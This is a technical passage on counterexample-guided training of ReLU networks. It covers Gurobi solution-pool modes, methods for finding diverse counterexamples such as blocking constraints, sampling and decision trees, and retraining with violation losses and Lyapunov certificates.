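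In the three-neuron example, the first phase solves the same three linear programs as before and stores the nodes z1 = 0 and z1 = 1. The second phase then continues from both nodes.

| Values fixed | Maximum of the relaxation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| z1 = 0 | 1.5 | x = −1, already in the pool; split on z2 |
| z1 = 0, z2 = 0 | none | x would be 0, where y is too small |
| z1 = 0, z2 = 1 | 1.5 | x = −1 again; split on z3 |
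| z1 = 0, z2 = 1, z3 = 0 | 1.5 | x = −1 again |
| z1 = 0, z2 = 1, z3 = 1 | none | x cannot be below 0 and above 1 |
| z1 = 1 | 1.5 | z2 is fractional; split on z2 |
| z1 = 1, z2 = 0 | 1 | new: x = 1 with z3 = 0; split on z3 |
| z1 = 1, z2 = 0, z3 = 0 | 1 | x = 1 again |
| z1 = 1, z2 = 0, z3 = 1 | 1 | new: some x from 1 to 2 |
| z1 = 1, z2 = 1 | none | x would be 0, where y is too small |

Finding the worst counterexample took three linear programs, and collecting the other two takes ten more. A real solver would avoid some of these, for instance by deducing from z1 = 0 that x is at most 0 and that neuron 3 must be off. It would still do extra work, because a search for all counterexamples has to explore the node z1 = 1. Ordinary branch and bound could drop that node because it could not beat 1.5.

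PoolGap reduces this work. With a limit of 1.2, the solver could drop the node z1 = 1, z2 = 0 as soon as it found that the node's maximum was 1. It would not need the final split on z3, and the second phase would need eight programs.

The main alternative is the sequential method, which solves the program, adds a constraint that forbids the solution, and solves it again. The inventors of the one-tree algorithm found it significantly faster than earlier methods, but van der Leeden got the opposite result with new implementations of the one-tree and sequential methods. On a set of standard optimization problems, the sequential method found ten solutions within 1% of the optimum about 500 times faster on average than the one-tree method. However, this one-tree implementation was about 2,000 times slower than the original, so the comparison mostly shows how much speed depends on the implementation.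 This is a reason to use a solver's built-in pool instead of reimplementing the method.

### What a pool can miss

Mode 1 can miss counterexamples even when the user asks for more than exist, because presolve may remove solutions as long as at least one optimal solution remains. In the example, it could remove the whole right-hand range without affecting the maximum at x = −1. Mode 2 searches all valid solutions. Gurobi's *Finding all feasible solutions for an MILP problem* confirms that combining this mode with the maximum PoolSolutions value of 2 billion makes Gurobi look for every distinct solution, if there are no more than 2 billion.

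Replying to Akram in *Finding all feasible solutions*, a Gurobi developer attributed the difference between the modes to "dual reductions", simplifications that may discard even optimal solutions as long as one remains. Mode 2 disables them. The developer suggested that mode 1 with DualReductions set to 0 might be equivalent to mode 2. According to the current documentation, mode 1 may also miss solutions because of symmetry handling, which lets the solver skip solutions that are mirror images of others.

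Switching to mode 2 after a run in mode 0 or 1 doesn't recover the missing solutions, because the solver has already removed them. According to Gurobi, the user must reset the model first. This is easy to overlook in a program that looks for the worst counterexample and then searches for more.

In mode 2, a non-zero tolerance on the optimality gap can also leave out a solution that is slightly better than the worst one in the pool. The code sets MIPGap to 0 to rule this out. For retraining, such a small difference in violation hardly matters, and a non-zero tolerance may let the solver stop much sooner.

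If the solver reaches a time limit, PoolObjBound shows which solutions in the pool are certain to be among the best. It bounds the objective of every solution not yet in the pool, whereas the ordinary bound covers all solutions. Suppose the search in the example stopped after the first phase, with x = −1 and x = 1 in the pool. PoolObjBound would be 1.5, the bound of the unfinished node z1 = 1. The solution with y = 1.5 would certainly be among the best, but the one with y = 1 might not be, since an undiscovered solution could have y between 1 and 1.5. Once the solver split that node on z2, the bound would fall to 1 and the second solution would be certain too.

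In modes 0 and 1, PoolObjBound always equals the ordinary bound, so it gives less information about the extra solutions. In mode 2, a status of "optimal" means that Gurobi found either the requested number of best solutions or every solution that exists. In the example, that status and a SolCount of 3 prove that no fourth solution exists. An incomplete pool can still be used for training, because each counterexample in it is genuine whether or not it is among the ten worst.

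### The cost of a systematic search

The number of linear pieces limits how many distinct counterexamples a pool can contain, but the limit is often very high. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the maximum number of pieces for one layer of m ReLUs with d inputs as the sum of the binomial coefficients C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d). For three ReLUs and one input, the maximum is 1 + 3 = 4, but the example has only three pieces because neurons 1 and 2 switch at the same point. A layer of 50 ReLUs with five inputs can have up to 2,369,936 pieces.

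The same paper used the one-tree method in CPLEX to count the linear pieces of small digit classifiers. This is close to running mode 2 with no limit on the number of solutions and no rule to violate. Each network had 22 neurons in two hidden layers, and the count covered every possible picture. Counting was fastest with one neuron in the first layer and 21 in the second. The median time was about 450,000 times longer with 19 in the first and three in the second, although both layouts need the same number of binary variables. The difference reflects how many solutions the solver had to list, since a narrow first layer keeps the number of pieces small.

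These times are an extreme case for counterexample-guided training, where a pool of ten lets the solver stop long before it has listed every piece. The constraint on y and the small input sets of most specifications also exclude many patterns. The times still show that asking for all counterexamples is unrealistic for all but the smallest networks. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) reaches the same conclusion about counting pieces, because solvers generally have to count the solutions one by one.

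Spreading one mixed-integer program over several machines helps less here than in an ordinary search, because Gurobi's distributed solver supports only mode 0. It tends to find many solutions along the way, but you can't ask it for the n best.

For retraining, it is therefore sensible to start with the incidental solutions from mode 0. If there are too few, mode 1 can add more without having to prove that they are the worst. Mode 2 is worth the extra computation when the user needs the worst violation in each of several pieces, or a complete list for a small network.

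### Getting counterexamples that are far apart

The n best solutions are often close together. Dominguez Velad and Belov ran mode 2 on a problem with 1,200 integer variables in *Retrieve Solution pool with AMPL and Gurobi* and asked for five solutions. Three had the optimal value of 27,061 and two had 27,059. Four of the solutions differed from the first in only two to four variables each. The same can happen with a network if the worst violation lies near a point where many linear pieces meet, because each piece can contribute a nearly identical counterexample.

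The simplest remedy is to compare the inputs after the run and keep only one from any group within a chosen distance of each other. This removes copies but can leave very few points. A better approach is to request a larger pool, say 200 solutions, and select ten that are well spread. One way to select them is to start with the worst counterexample and repeatedly add the one farthest from its nearest selected neighbour. If the pool in the example contained −1, 1 and 2, this method would select −1 first and 2 second.

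*How to select a small set of diverse solutions* (2009) studies exact and approximate methods for the selection step. They work well when only binary variables count towards the distance, but have scaling problems with general integer and continuous variables. The simple method above avoids an exact search, but its selection may not be the most diverse possible.

Selection cannot help if the larger pool contains only similar solutions. Ahanor, Medal and Trapp (2022) point out that this often happens with the one-tree method, because many problems have over 10,000 solutions close to the optimum and the solver has to stop after finding a fraction of them. *DiversiTree* changes the order in which the solver explores the tree by scoring each open node on a weighted average of its bound, its depth, and how much its partly fixed variables differ from the solutions already found. On 36 standard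 optimization problems, it produced solution sets up to 190% more diverse than the one-tree method did, and its running time stayed within 15% of that of ordinary node selection rules. It requires a solver that lets users replace the node selection rule, such as SCIP, which Ahanor and colleagues used.

*Diversity of solutions* (2026) treats choosing the whole pool as one optimization problem. It maximizes the total distance between all pairs of solutions and requires every solution to be close to the optimum.

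Both methods measure Hamming distance, the number of binary variables with different values. For a ReLU network, this is the number of neurons in different states, which can be a poor guide to the distance between inputs. In the example, moving from x = −0.001 to x = 0.001 changes two of the three neurons, while moving from x = 0.5 to x = 2 changes only one. At x = 1, even two solutions with the same input can have a distance of 1. Diverse activation patterns may still be useful in training, since each represents a different linear function, but someone who wants to cover the input set should measure distances between inputs.

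Another option is to build the distance into the program as a constraint. Suppose c is a known counterexample, perhaps from an earlier training round, and the next one must differ from it by at least d in at least one input. For each input i, the program needs two binary variables, p_i and q_i, and a large constant M:

- x_i ≥ c_i + d − M·(1 − p_i)
- x_i ≤ c_i − d + M·(1 − q_i)
- the sum of all p_i and q_i is at least 1

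If p_i is 1, input i must be at least d above the old value, and if q_i is 1, it must be at least d below. With c = −1 and d = 0.5 in the example, the constraints exclude every x below −0.5, so any counterexample the solver now returns comes from the right-hand range. The method takes much more computation with many inputs, since a picture of 784 pixels needs 1,568 extra binary variables for each excluded point. The extra variables should also have PoolIgnore set to 1, because otherwise a picture that differs enough in several pixels could enter the pool many times with different values of p and q.

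Gurobi's staff suggested to Austin a method that needs no extra variables. After finding one solution, the user keeps the constraint on solution quality and changes the objective to reward different binary values. If the first solution is x = −1, where only neuron 2 is on, the new objective would be to minimize z2 − z1 − z3, subject to y ≥ 0.8. This objective equals −2 when neurons 1 and 3 are on and −1 when only neuron 1 is on, so the solver would choose the first pattern and return some x from 1 to 2. Each additional counterexample takes another solve.

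The work on counting linear pieces changes the objective in a different way, which can separate the two copies of x = 1 within a single call. A neuron whose sum is zero can count as either on or off, so the solver might count a piece that exists only on a boundary. To prevent this, the program maximizes f, the smallest output among the neurons that are on, and ignores solutions in which f is zero. With y ≥ 0.8 as a constraint, this objective gives three different inputs: x = −1 for neuron 2 alone, x = 1 for neuron 1 alone, and x = 2 for neurons 1 and 3, because neuron 3's output grows as x moves away from 1. All three solutions have f = 1. The solver no longer maximizes the violation within each piece, although in this example it still finds the largest violation in each.

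## Other ways to get many counterexamples

Some mixed-integer solvers have a solution pool, which for a ReLU network returns roughly one counterexample per linear piece. Getting many points from the same piece requires another method, as does getting several counterexamples from an SMT solver, which normally returns one solution per call. The alternatives range from excluding the first counterexample and solving again to mapping every region where the network breaks the rule.

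### Forbidding a counterexample and solving again

A blocking constraint forbids the counterexample just found, so the next run must return a different one. In the version Peruffo and colleagues describe for SMT solvers, if the solver returns the input c, the next query includes the condition x ≠ c. They consider this computationally demanding because each further counterexample needs another complete query, and the queries must run one after the other.

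The new counterexample may also add almost nothing. A range of failing inputs contains infinitely many counterexamples, and x ≠ c removes only one. After finding x = 0.9 in the three-neuron network, an SMT solver could return x = 0.9001. A solver that maximizes the violation is even more likely to return a near-copy. It first returns x = −1, and the user has to block that point with a margin, such as x ≥ −0.999999. The solver then returns x = −0.999999.

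Blocking a box around each counterexample avoids this. In a mixed-integer program, the constraint from the previous section with two binary variables per input can block the box. With a distance of 0.1, the first four runs return x = −1, −0.9, −0.8 and −0.7. The fifth reaches the right-hand range, because y = 1 there is higher than the 0.9 at x = −0.6. With the distance of 0.5 from the earlier example, the second run reaches that range. However, larger boxes can hide separate problems that lie close together. If a run finds nothing, the solver has proved only that any remaining counterexamples lie inside the blocked boxes.

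*On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification* (2025) uses this method to get more out of each label a person provides. A verifier looks for small changes to a labelled input that alter the network's answer, excludes a small region around each one it finds, and keeps searching until it reaches a time limit. The paper argues that this produces more varied counterexamples than a simple gradient attack, which only moves in one direction from the original input.

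A mixed-integer program can also block a whole linear piece with a single constraint and no new variables. At x = −1, only neuron 2 is on, and the constraint

z1 + (1 − z2) + z3 ≥ 1

requires at least one neuron to change state. The next run returns a point with y = 1 from the right-hand side. Blocking each pattern in turn gives the same three patterns as the solution pool, and a fourth run proves that there are no others. However, each run starts a new search, while the pool continues the same one.

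### Sampling around a counterexample

Peruffo and colleagues get more counterexamples without further solver calls. They generate random points close to the counterexample, which are likely to break the rule too because the network's output is continuous. They then increase each point's violation with gradient steps, as in a gradient attack, which takes very little time.

Suppose the solver returns x = 0.9 and the cloud consists of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 1.1. The first two points satisfy the rule y ≤ 0.8. Small gradient steps move them and the original point right until they reach about x = 1, where the output becomes flat. The steps make the violations more severe, and all five points are now counterexamples, but most of them are nearly identical. None is in the left-hand range, where the worst violation is.

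Peruffo and colleagues ran no comparison without the cloud, so their results give little evidence of how much it helps. They found certificates for all eight test systems, starting from 500 or 1,000 random samples, whereas an earlier method used up to 2.1 million. But two of the eight networks passed their first check, so those runs never used a counterexample. Five more passed on the second check, after a single batch, and the last needed eight rounds.

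Later work uses simpler clouds of points, without the gradient steps. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) samples points near each counterexample from Marabou, in the hope that the network learns smooth behaviour there instead of overfitting to one point. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) makes 20 copies of each counterexample with random noise added. Both methods require the user to choose how far from the counterexample to sample.

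### Using a second program to choose the sampling region

Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2023), in *Enriching Neural Network Training Dataset to Improve Worst-Case Performance Guarantees*, let the solver choose that distance. Their networks help power grid operators decide how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without exceeding physical limits. Solving this problem exactly takes a long time, so a network predicts the solution from the demand at each point of the grid. A prediction breaks the rule if it puts a generator above its maximum or below its minimum output, and the violation is how far the output falls outside those limits.

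The method has three steps:

1. A mixed-integer program finds the input with the largest violation.
2. A second program finds the input farthest from it whose violation is at least a share α of the largest one. The distance is the largest change in any single input.
3. This distance defines a cube centred on the worst input. New training points come from a Gaussian distribution with the same centre, restricted to the cube.

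An α close to 1 gives a small cube. In the three-neuron network with α = 0.9, the second program searches for inputs with a violation of at least 0.63, which is 90% of the worst violation, at x = −1. The input farthest from x = −1 that meets this threshold is x = −0.953, so the new points come from within 0.047 of the worst one.

The second program can be easier to solve than the first. If the cube is small, a neuron whose sum is far from zero at the worst input probably stays in the same state throughout the cube. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis therefore fix the binary variable of every neuron whose sum at that input is more than 10% of the way from zero to its bound. This assumes without proof that those neurons don't change state, so the solver could miss violations farther from the worst input.

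The program shows that one input at that distance has a large violation, but not that the inputs in between do. With α = 0.25 and no fixed neurons, the farthest input in the example with a large enough violation is x = 2, since its violation of 0.2 is more than a quarter of 0.7. The cube then covers all allowed inputs, and 44% of them satisfy the rule. Fixing the neurons prevents this here by confining the search to the left-hand piece, which gives a distance of 0.35.

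With several inputs, the problem can arise even in a small cube. Suppose the violation is 1 at the worst point and falls by 20 per unit in one direction but by only 1 per unit in another. With α = 0.9, the farthest input is 0.1 away in the second direction, so the cube also extends 0.1 in the first. Fewer than half of the points in the cube then break the rule.

A guarantee would require the opposite program, which finds the nearest input that satisfies the rule. Every allowed input closer than that is a counterexample. In the example, the nearest acceptable input to x = −1 is x = −0.533, so every allowed input less than 0.467 from −1 breaks the rule. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses a verifier to seek the same kind of guarantee for image classifiers, finding large boxes that provably contain only adversarial examples.

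The missing guarantee may not matter much for training on power grids. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis train on the new points without labeling them as failures, and penalize predictions that violate the grid's physical equations and limits. This penalty makes sense for any input, and it saves them from computing the correct solution for each point.

The experiments tested the method on four standard grid models with 39 to 162 nodes. Each network had three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs and trained for 600 iterations on 5,000 points. The method added 1,000 points every 200 iterations. The comparison networks received 2,000 extra random points at the start to keep the training sets similar in size.

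| Grid | Worst violation, random points (MVA) | Worst violation, targeted points (MVA) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 nodes | 6.08 | 4.18 | 31% |
| 57 nodes | 1,280 | 304 | 76% |
| 118 nodes | 1,879 | 600 | 68% |
| 162 nodes | 7,552 | 5,212 | 31% |

MVA (megavolt-amperes) is a unit of electrical power. The average prediction error also fell slightly on all four grids, so improving the worst case did not reduce typical accuracy. The cubes shrank too, by a third to four-fifths. But no network fully satisfied the rule. The worst remaining violation is less than 0.1% of the maximum total load on the grid with 39 nodes, but 13% to 43% on the other three. The experiment shows that targeted points are better than random ones. It doesn't show whether the cube is better than the worst input alone, because no run added only that input.

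An earlier study from the same group, *Closing the Loop* (Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues, 2022), instead used the solver to decide where not to sample. The researchers trained networks to predict the stability of a planned wind power hub in the North Sea and needed more data near the limit between stable and unstable operation. For each corner of the four-dimensional input space, a mixed-integer program found the nearest input whose predicted stability came close to that limit. The network predicted that everything closer to the corner was clearly stable or clearly unstable, so they took 200 new points from the rest of the space.

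This excluded only about 40 to 50% of the input space. A simpler method worked better. They ran the partly trained network on a million random inputs and chose 200 whose predictions were near the limit. This gave lower errors near the limit than the solver-based method for every kind of initial dataset they tried. The network has only four inputs, so a million samples cover the space densely, and the result may not hold for larger problems.

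### Finding whole regions of counterexamples

All these methods start from individual counterexamples. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) instead gives an algorithm that can use any verifier to list every region where the network breaks the rule. The algorithm checks whether any input in a box breaks the rule and whether any input satisfies it. If the inputs all break the rule or all satisfy it, the box needs no further work. Otherwise, the algorithm cuts the box in half and repeats both checks on each half.

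In the three-neuron network, the full range from −1 to 2 contains both kinds of input, as do its two halves. The next cut gives four boxes:

| Range of x | Breaks the rule somewhere | Satisfies it somewhere | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.25 | yes | yes | split again |
| −0.25 to 0.5 | no | yes | no counterexamples |
| 0.5 to 1.25 | yes | yes | split again |
| 1.25 to 2 | yes | no | only counterexamples |

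Each further round of cuts leaves two undecided boxes, one around each end of the acceptable range. After ten rounds, they make up 0.2% of the input range. With more input variables, the boundary between acceptable and failing inputs is a surface instead of two points, and the number of boxes needed to follow it can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

Marzari and colleagues proved that counting the failing inputs is #P-complete, so it is intractable in general, as is counting linear pieces. On networks with two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs, the algorithm took more than three hours with two inputs and exceeded the 24-hour limit with five or ten. It also ran out of time on every ACAS Xu network they list for the second of the ten rules.

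They therefore developed a faster method that estimates how many inputs fail. It samples some counterexamples, cuts the input set so that about half of the samples lie on each side, keeps one side at random, and repeats until the remaining box is small enough for an exact count. It then estimates the total from that count and the number and position of the cuts. After 350 repetitions, it gives a range that contains the true total with at least 99% confidence. For one of the ACAS Xu networks, it estimated in four hours that between 2.35% and 5.22% of the inputs in the specification break the rule. Such an estimate would help to compare two unsafe networks, but it doesn't show where to find new training points.

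Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, approximate the regions themselves, using decision trees. A decision tree divides the input set with a series of cuts such as "is x above 0.8?", so each of its endpoints, or leaves, corresponds to a box. The method works as follows:

1. Run the network on 20,000 random inputs and label each one by whether its output has the property of interest, such as breaking a rule.
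2. Train many small decision trees on random selections of these inputs, and keep every box that contains only inputs with the property.
3. Make sure that each box contains enough samples, drawing new ones if necessary, and discard the box if any of the new samples lacks the property.

The third step provides a statistical guarantee. If the property holds in less than a fraction R of a box's volume, the chance that it holds at all n random samples is below R^n. To keep this chance below 0.001 for R = 0.995, n must be at least ln(0.001)/ln(0.995), which rounds up to 1,379. A box that passes therefore has the property in at least 99.5% of its volume, with 99.9% confidence. Skipping this step on the hardest task tested raised the share of wrong points from 0.3% to 3.4%.

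On aircraft collision avoidance networks, an exact method took an average of 6,352 seconds to describe the inputs that produce a given advisory, using 131 regions. The trees covered 90.5% of those inputs with 15 boxes in 0.3 seconds. A method that proves its boxes correct also used 15 boxes and took 12.8 seconds. On the hardest task, that method covered 79% in 656 seconds, while the trees covered 90% in 66 seconds.

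The trees find very small regions less reliably. If one input in 100,000 breaks the rule, 20,000 random samples will contain no counterexample about four times out of five. Marzari and colleagues also prove a lower limit on coverage, assuming that the regions consist of boxes of a minimum size, but this limit can be weak. For six inputs and regions ten grid steps wide in every direction, it is only 26%. In practice, they estimate the coverage from fresh samples.

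### Training on enumerated regions

Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, build this method into counterexample-guided training. Hamilton–Jacobi analysis is a way to find the states from which a controlled system, such as a robot arm, can stay safe forever. Clement and colleagues train a small network to represent a set of such states, which includes every state where the network's output is zero or less. Each state in the set must respect the safety limits, and the controller's next step from it must lead to another state in the set. A state in the set that fails either condition is a counterexample.

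At regular intervals, the program uses decision trees to find boxes in which these conditions probably fail. It samples states from the boxes, checks each one, and trains only on real counterexamples, so errors in the boxes only waste some samples. If the boxes yield too few counterexamples, the program also searches near earlier ones. After a set number of rounds without a new counterexample, it calls a mixed-integer solver with the encoding of Tjeng and colleagues. The solver either certifies the network or returns one more counterexample for training.

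Clement and colleagues mainly compare their method with a 2025 method by Yang and four co-workers, which uses a gradient attack instead of the trees. They argue that such an attack can miss violations far from its starting points, which triggers a slow solver call too early. They tuned both methods separately with the same budget and averaged the results over three runs. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the gradient attack and the second is for the trees.

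| Task | State variables | Safe states certified (%) | Solver calls | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9 / 97.4 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 219 / 108 |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 94.3 / 94.6 | 1.3 / 1.0 | 5,793 / 1,287 |
| Model racing car (RoboRacer) | 4 | none / 61.6 | – / 6.3 | timeout / 1,729 |
| Pole on a cart (CartPole) | 4 | 45.9 / 45.0 | 4.7 / 2.0 | 8,326 / 1,970 |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0 / 69.9 | 9.0 / 7.0 | 7,955 / 1,732 |

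The third column shows the share of truly safe states that lie in the certified set. Clement and colleagues estimated it by simulating 100 steps from each of 100,000 random states. A larger share is more useful, because a network could pass the check by certifying very few states.

The trees reduced the total time on every task, by a factor of two to nearly five where both methods succeeded. But for the unicycle and the robot arm, the standard deviation of the gradient attack's times was larger than their mean, so a single slow run may explain much of the difference. The certified sets were clearly larger only for the robot arm and the racing car. For the pendulum and the unicycle, the gains were similar in size to the variation between runs.

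The final proof was also faster on three of the four tasks that both methods completed. On CartPole, it took 5 seconds instead of 22. The proof for the robot arm took longer, 70 seconds instead of 47, possibly because its certified set was much larger.

The main weakness of the trees is that their boxes have sides parallel to the axes, so they follow curved boundaries poorly. The boundary of CartPole's safe set is curved, and many samples from the boxes therefore contribute nothing to training. The certified set was 0.9 percentage points smaller than with the gradient attack, a difference well within the variation between runs. Clement and colleagues suggest that tilted boxes or general polyhedra might fit better.

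Two further experiments test where the improvement comes from. The first replaced the trees with uniform random sampling and left the rest of the loop unchanged. On the pendulum, random sampling needed 1,934 training iterations on average, compared with 1,563 for the trees. On the robot arm, random sampling produced no certified network within 5,000 iterations, while the trees took 2,129. The arm has six state variables, and random samples apparently hit the remaining counterexamples too rarely.

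The second experiment varied the verifier and the size of the network on the pendulum task. The table gives the average number of iterations.

| Hidden layers | Verifier | Gradient attack | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 ReLUs | mixed-integer solver | 2,014 | 1,563 |
| 2 × 32 ReLUs | α,β-CROWN | 1,866 | 1,704 |
| 2 × 64 ReLUs | mixed-integer solver | 965 | 496 |
| 2 × 64 ReLUs | α,β-CROWN | 906 | 609 |

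The trees needed fewer iterations in all four cases, although the second difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The advantage therefore probably does not depend on one particular verifier. The pendulum is the easiest of the five tasks, so the experiment gives less evidence about how the method scales.

Exact enumeration is also used in training. *Hyperlyve* (2026) describes a verifier that enumerates ReLU networks exactly to check whether they are valid Lyapunov functions. In one example, a second network keeps a pendulum upright. Each check returns a set of real counterexamples from across the input set. For the condition that the function must be positive, each counterexample is the worst in its region. The training loop keeps all earlier counterexamples and adds a new, evenly spread sample in every round.

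### How these methods compare with a solution pool

The methods differ in how widely they search and in what they prove about the points they return.

| Method | Spread of the points | Extra solver work | What is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution pool | about one per linear piece, often close together | a longer search | every point is a counterexample; mode 2 can show that no other pattern has one |
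| Blocking boxes | at least the chosen distance apart | one run per point | every point is a counterexample; a final run without a result rules out others outside the boxes |
| Cloud around a counterexample | local | none | only the original point |
| Two mixed-integer programs | usually local | one more program | the centre is the worst input |
| Decision trees | across the whole input set | none | each box consists mostly of counterexamples, with high confidence |
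| Exact enumeration | every region | exponential in the worst case | the list is complete |

Sampled points are not certain to be counterexamples, but running the network on a few thousand of them to check takes little time. Missing whole regions of failures is a bigger problem. A cloud of points around x = 0.9 will not reveal the failures near x = −1, however many points it contains, whereas a pool in mode 2 will find them. The trees can find both ranges without a solver, but only if the initial samples include points from both.

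A pool and a cloud also work well together, since the pool supplies points from different pieces and the cloud adds points near each of them. *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks* (Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, 2024) combines them for a household robot. Under one rule, mopping the floor must be the lowest-rated action when a child is within 0.6 metres. In each round, Gurobi returns up to 50 counterexamples. The method corrects the network's output for each one, samples 20 points around the result, and keeps those that satisfy the rule.

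For small networks, the pool added little to the total time. With eight hidden layers of seven ReLUs, nearly every call returned the full 50 counterexamples, and solving took 9 seconds over 22 rounds, compared with 1,317 seconds for training. But for one of the networks with ten layers of ten ReLUs, solving took 5,772 seconds over 41 rounds. Even with 50 counterexamples per call, it took 16 to 65 rounds to satisfy the rule. Each round trained a new network from random weights, which may have let old mistakes return.

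None of these studies tests whether several counterexamples per call are better than one. Zavatteri and colleagues have no run with a single counterexample. Clement and colleagues vary where the counterexamples come from, and Boetius and colleagues vary how severe they are. A controlled test would run the same loop with pools of one and ten solutions, keep the solver and training method fixed, and compare the total time to a proof. It would also need clouds of equal size, to separate the effect of spread from the effect of more data.

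More counterexamples do not always help when the network is still poor. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports that without a good starting network, counterexamples could not easily be removed and accumulated until training failed. The method therefore trains the controller in a first stage and uses counterexamples only for fine-tuning. Clement and colleagues also begin with a pretrained network, so their results apply to later training, when the remaining failures are harder to find.

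## Retraining on the counterexamples

A verifier returns a counterexample as an input without the correct output. To train on it, engineers need either that output or a loss function that measures how much the network violates the property.

### Labels and violation losses

In *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*, Wei, Jia and colleagues verify neural networks and retrain them on the counterexamples. One of their networks replaces a database index. It predicts a record's position from its key and must be within 1,000 positions of the right one. Every key has a right position in the database, since even a missing key has a place between its neighbours. The researchers therefore label each counterexample with its right position and add it to the training data.

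Other rules don't give a counterexample a single correct label. Suppose every input below 10 must give an output below 10, and the network outputs 20 for the input 5. Any output below 10 would satisfy the rule. For such cases, Wei and colleagues add the loss max(f(x) − 10, 0), which falls to zero once the output drops to 10.

Some rules compare a network's outputs on two inputs. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) deals with ReLU networks whose output must never fall when certain input features rise. An SMT solver searches for pairs of inputs that break this rule, and these pairs guide the training. The solver can check one feature at a time, because a network that is monotonic in each feature separately is monotonic in all of them together. If the three-neuron network had to be monotonic, x = −1 and x = 0 would be a counterexample pair, because the output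 falls from 1.5 to 0. Neither output is wrong by itself. A loss equal to the drop of 1.5 would push the first output down and the second up.

The original rule, y ≤ 0.8, illustrates how a violation loss changes the weights. Suppose training adjusts only the three output weights, which start at 1, 1.5 and −1. It takes small steps until the loss, max(y − 0.8, 0), reaches zero at the latest counterexample.

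| Counterexample | Output weights after training | Highest output after training |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | 1, 1.5, −1 | 1.5 at x = −1 |
| x = −1 | 1, 0.8, −1 | 1 from x = 1 to x = 2 |
| x = 2 | 0.92, 0.8, −1.04 | 0.92 at x = 1 |
| x = 1 | 0.8, 0.8, −1.04 | 0.8 at x = −1 and x = 1 |

Only neuron 2 is on at x = −1, so the first round changes only its weight and leaves the right-hand range unchanged. In the second round, the solver can return any x from 1 to 2. If it returns x = 2, training lowers the output there to 0.8, but x = 1 still breaks the rule, so a third round is necessary. If it returns x = 1 instead, the second round is the last. Training on a solution pool containing both −1 and 1 would have taken only one round.

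### Training a controller and its Lyapunov function

A Lyapunov function has no correct labels, because many functions can prove the same system stable. Dai and colleagues instead train on the violation of the Lyapunov conditions. Their method uses three networks. The first predicts a robot's next state from its current state and command, and its weights stay fixed. They train the other two together. One is the controller, which chooses the command, and the other is part of the Lyapunov function V.

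If φ is the third network and x* is the goal state, the Lyapunov function is

V(x) = φ(x) − φ(x*) + |R(x − x*)|₁,

where R is a matrix that training also adjusts, and the last term is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of R(x − x*). V is zero at the goal whatever the weights are. Without the last term, V would usually be linear near the goal, so it would be negative on one side.

That leaves two conditions, and each has its own mixed-integer program (MIP):

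- **V is positive away from the goal.** The first program maximizes ε₁·|R(x − x*)|₁ − V(x), where ε₁ is a small constant.
- **V falls by at least a fraction ε₂ in every step.** The second program maximizes V(x′) − V(x) + ε₂·V(x), where x′ is the next state.

If the condition holds, each maximum is zero, which is reached at the goal. Otherwise it is positive. For example, if ε₂ is 0.1 and V falls from 3 to 2.9 in one step, the violation is 0.2, because V should have fallen to 2.7. Training can reduce the violation by raising V at the current state, lowering it at the next one, or changing the controller so that the robot moves somewhere else.

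The first of their two training methods is a standard counterexample-guided loop:

1. Solve both programs, and stop if both maxima are zero within the solver's tolerance.
2. Add the worst counterexample and any others met during the search to the training data. Each condition has its own training set, because the two programs find different counterexamples.
3. Run gradient descent until the loss on both sets is zero or a maximum number of passes is reached, then return to step 1.

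The loss combines the violations in each set into one number and adds the two numbers. Dai and colleagues list three ways to combine them: the mean, the maximum, and the 4-norm, a smooth approximation of the maximum. For violations of 0.7 and 0.2, the mean is 0.45, the maximum is 0.7, and the 4-norm is 0.701. With the maximum, each training step uses only the worst state, while the mean gives every violation equal weight.

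Checking the whole region from the start would be hard, so training starts with a small box around the goal, and the box grows in stages. Each stage starts from the networks trained in the previous one. For a pendulum that must balance upright, the first box allows angles within 36 degrees of vertical and speeds of up to 1 radian per second, and training takes a few minutes. The final box allows every angle and speeds of up to 5 radians per second, and training finishes within three hours. For a drone that moves in a vertical plane (the 2D quadrotor), training takes 20 minutes for a small box and a day for a large one.

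The resulting controllers work well in simulation. From 10,000 random starting states, the 2D drone reached its goal 9,996 times with the neural controller and 8,078 times with a standard linear controller (LQR). Some of these states lay outside the verified box. The networks are tiny, though, with ten hidden neurons in the 2D drone's controller and 24 in its Lyapunov network.

### Differentiating the worst violation

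The second method of Dai and colleagues keeps no training set. It treats the maximum violation itself as the loss and changes the weights to reduce it. The difficulty is that this loss has no formula, because it is the result of a search. They obtain a gradient in four steps:

1. Solve the program to optimality.
2. Fix every binary variable at its optimal value, and keep only the active constraints, which are those that hold with equality at the solution.
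3. Write what remains as a system of linear equations, A·s = b, where s contains all the continuous variables. The maximum is then γ = cᵀA⁻¹b + d.
4. Differentiate this formula. The entries of A, b, c and d are explicit functions of the weights, so standard training software can do it.

The method takes one gradient step and solves both programs again.

In the three-neuron example, the worst input is x = −1. With the binary variables fixed, the equations are x = −1, h1 = 0, h2 = −x and h3 = 0, so the maximum output equals neuron 2's output weight, and its derivative with respect to that weight is 1. A violation loss at the fixed input x = −1 would give the same gradient.

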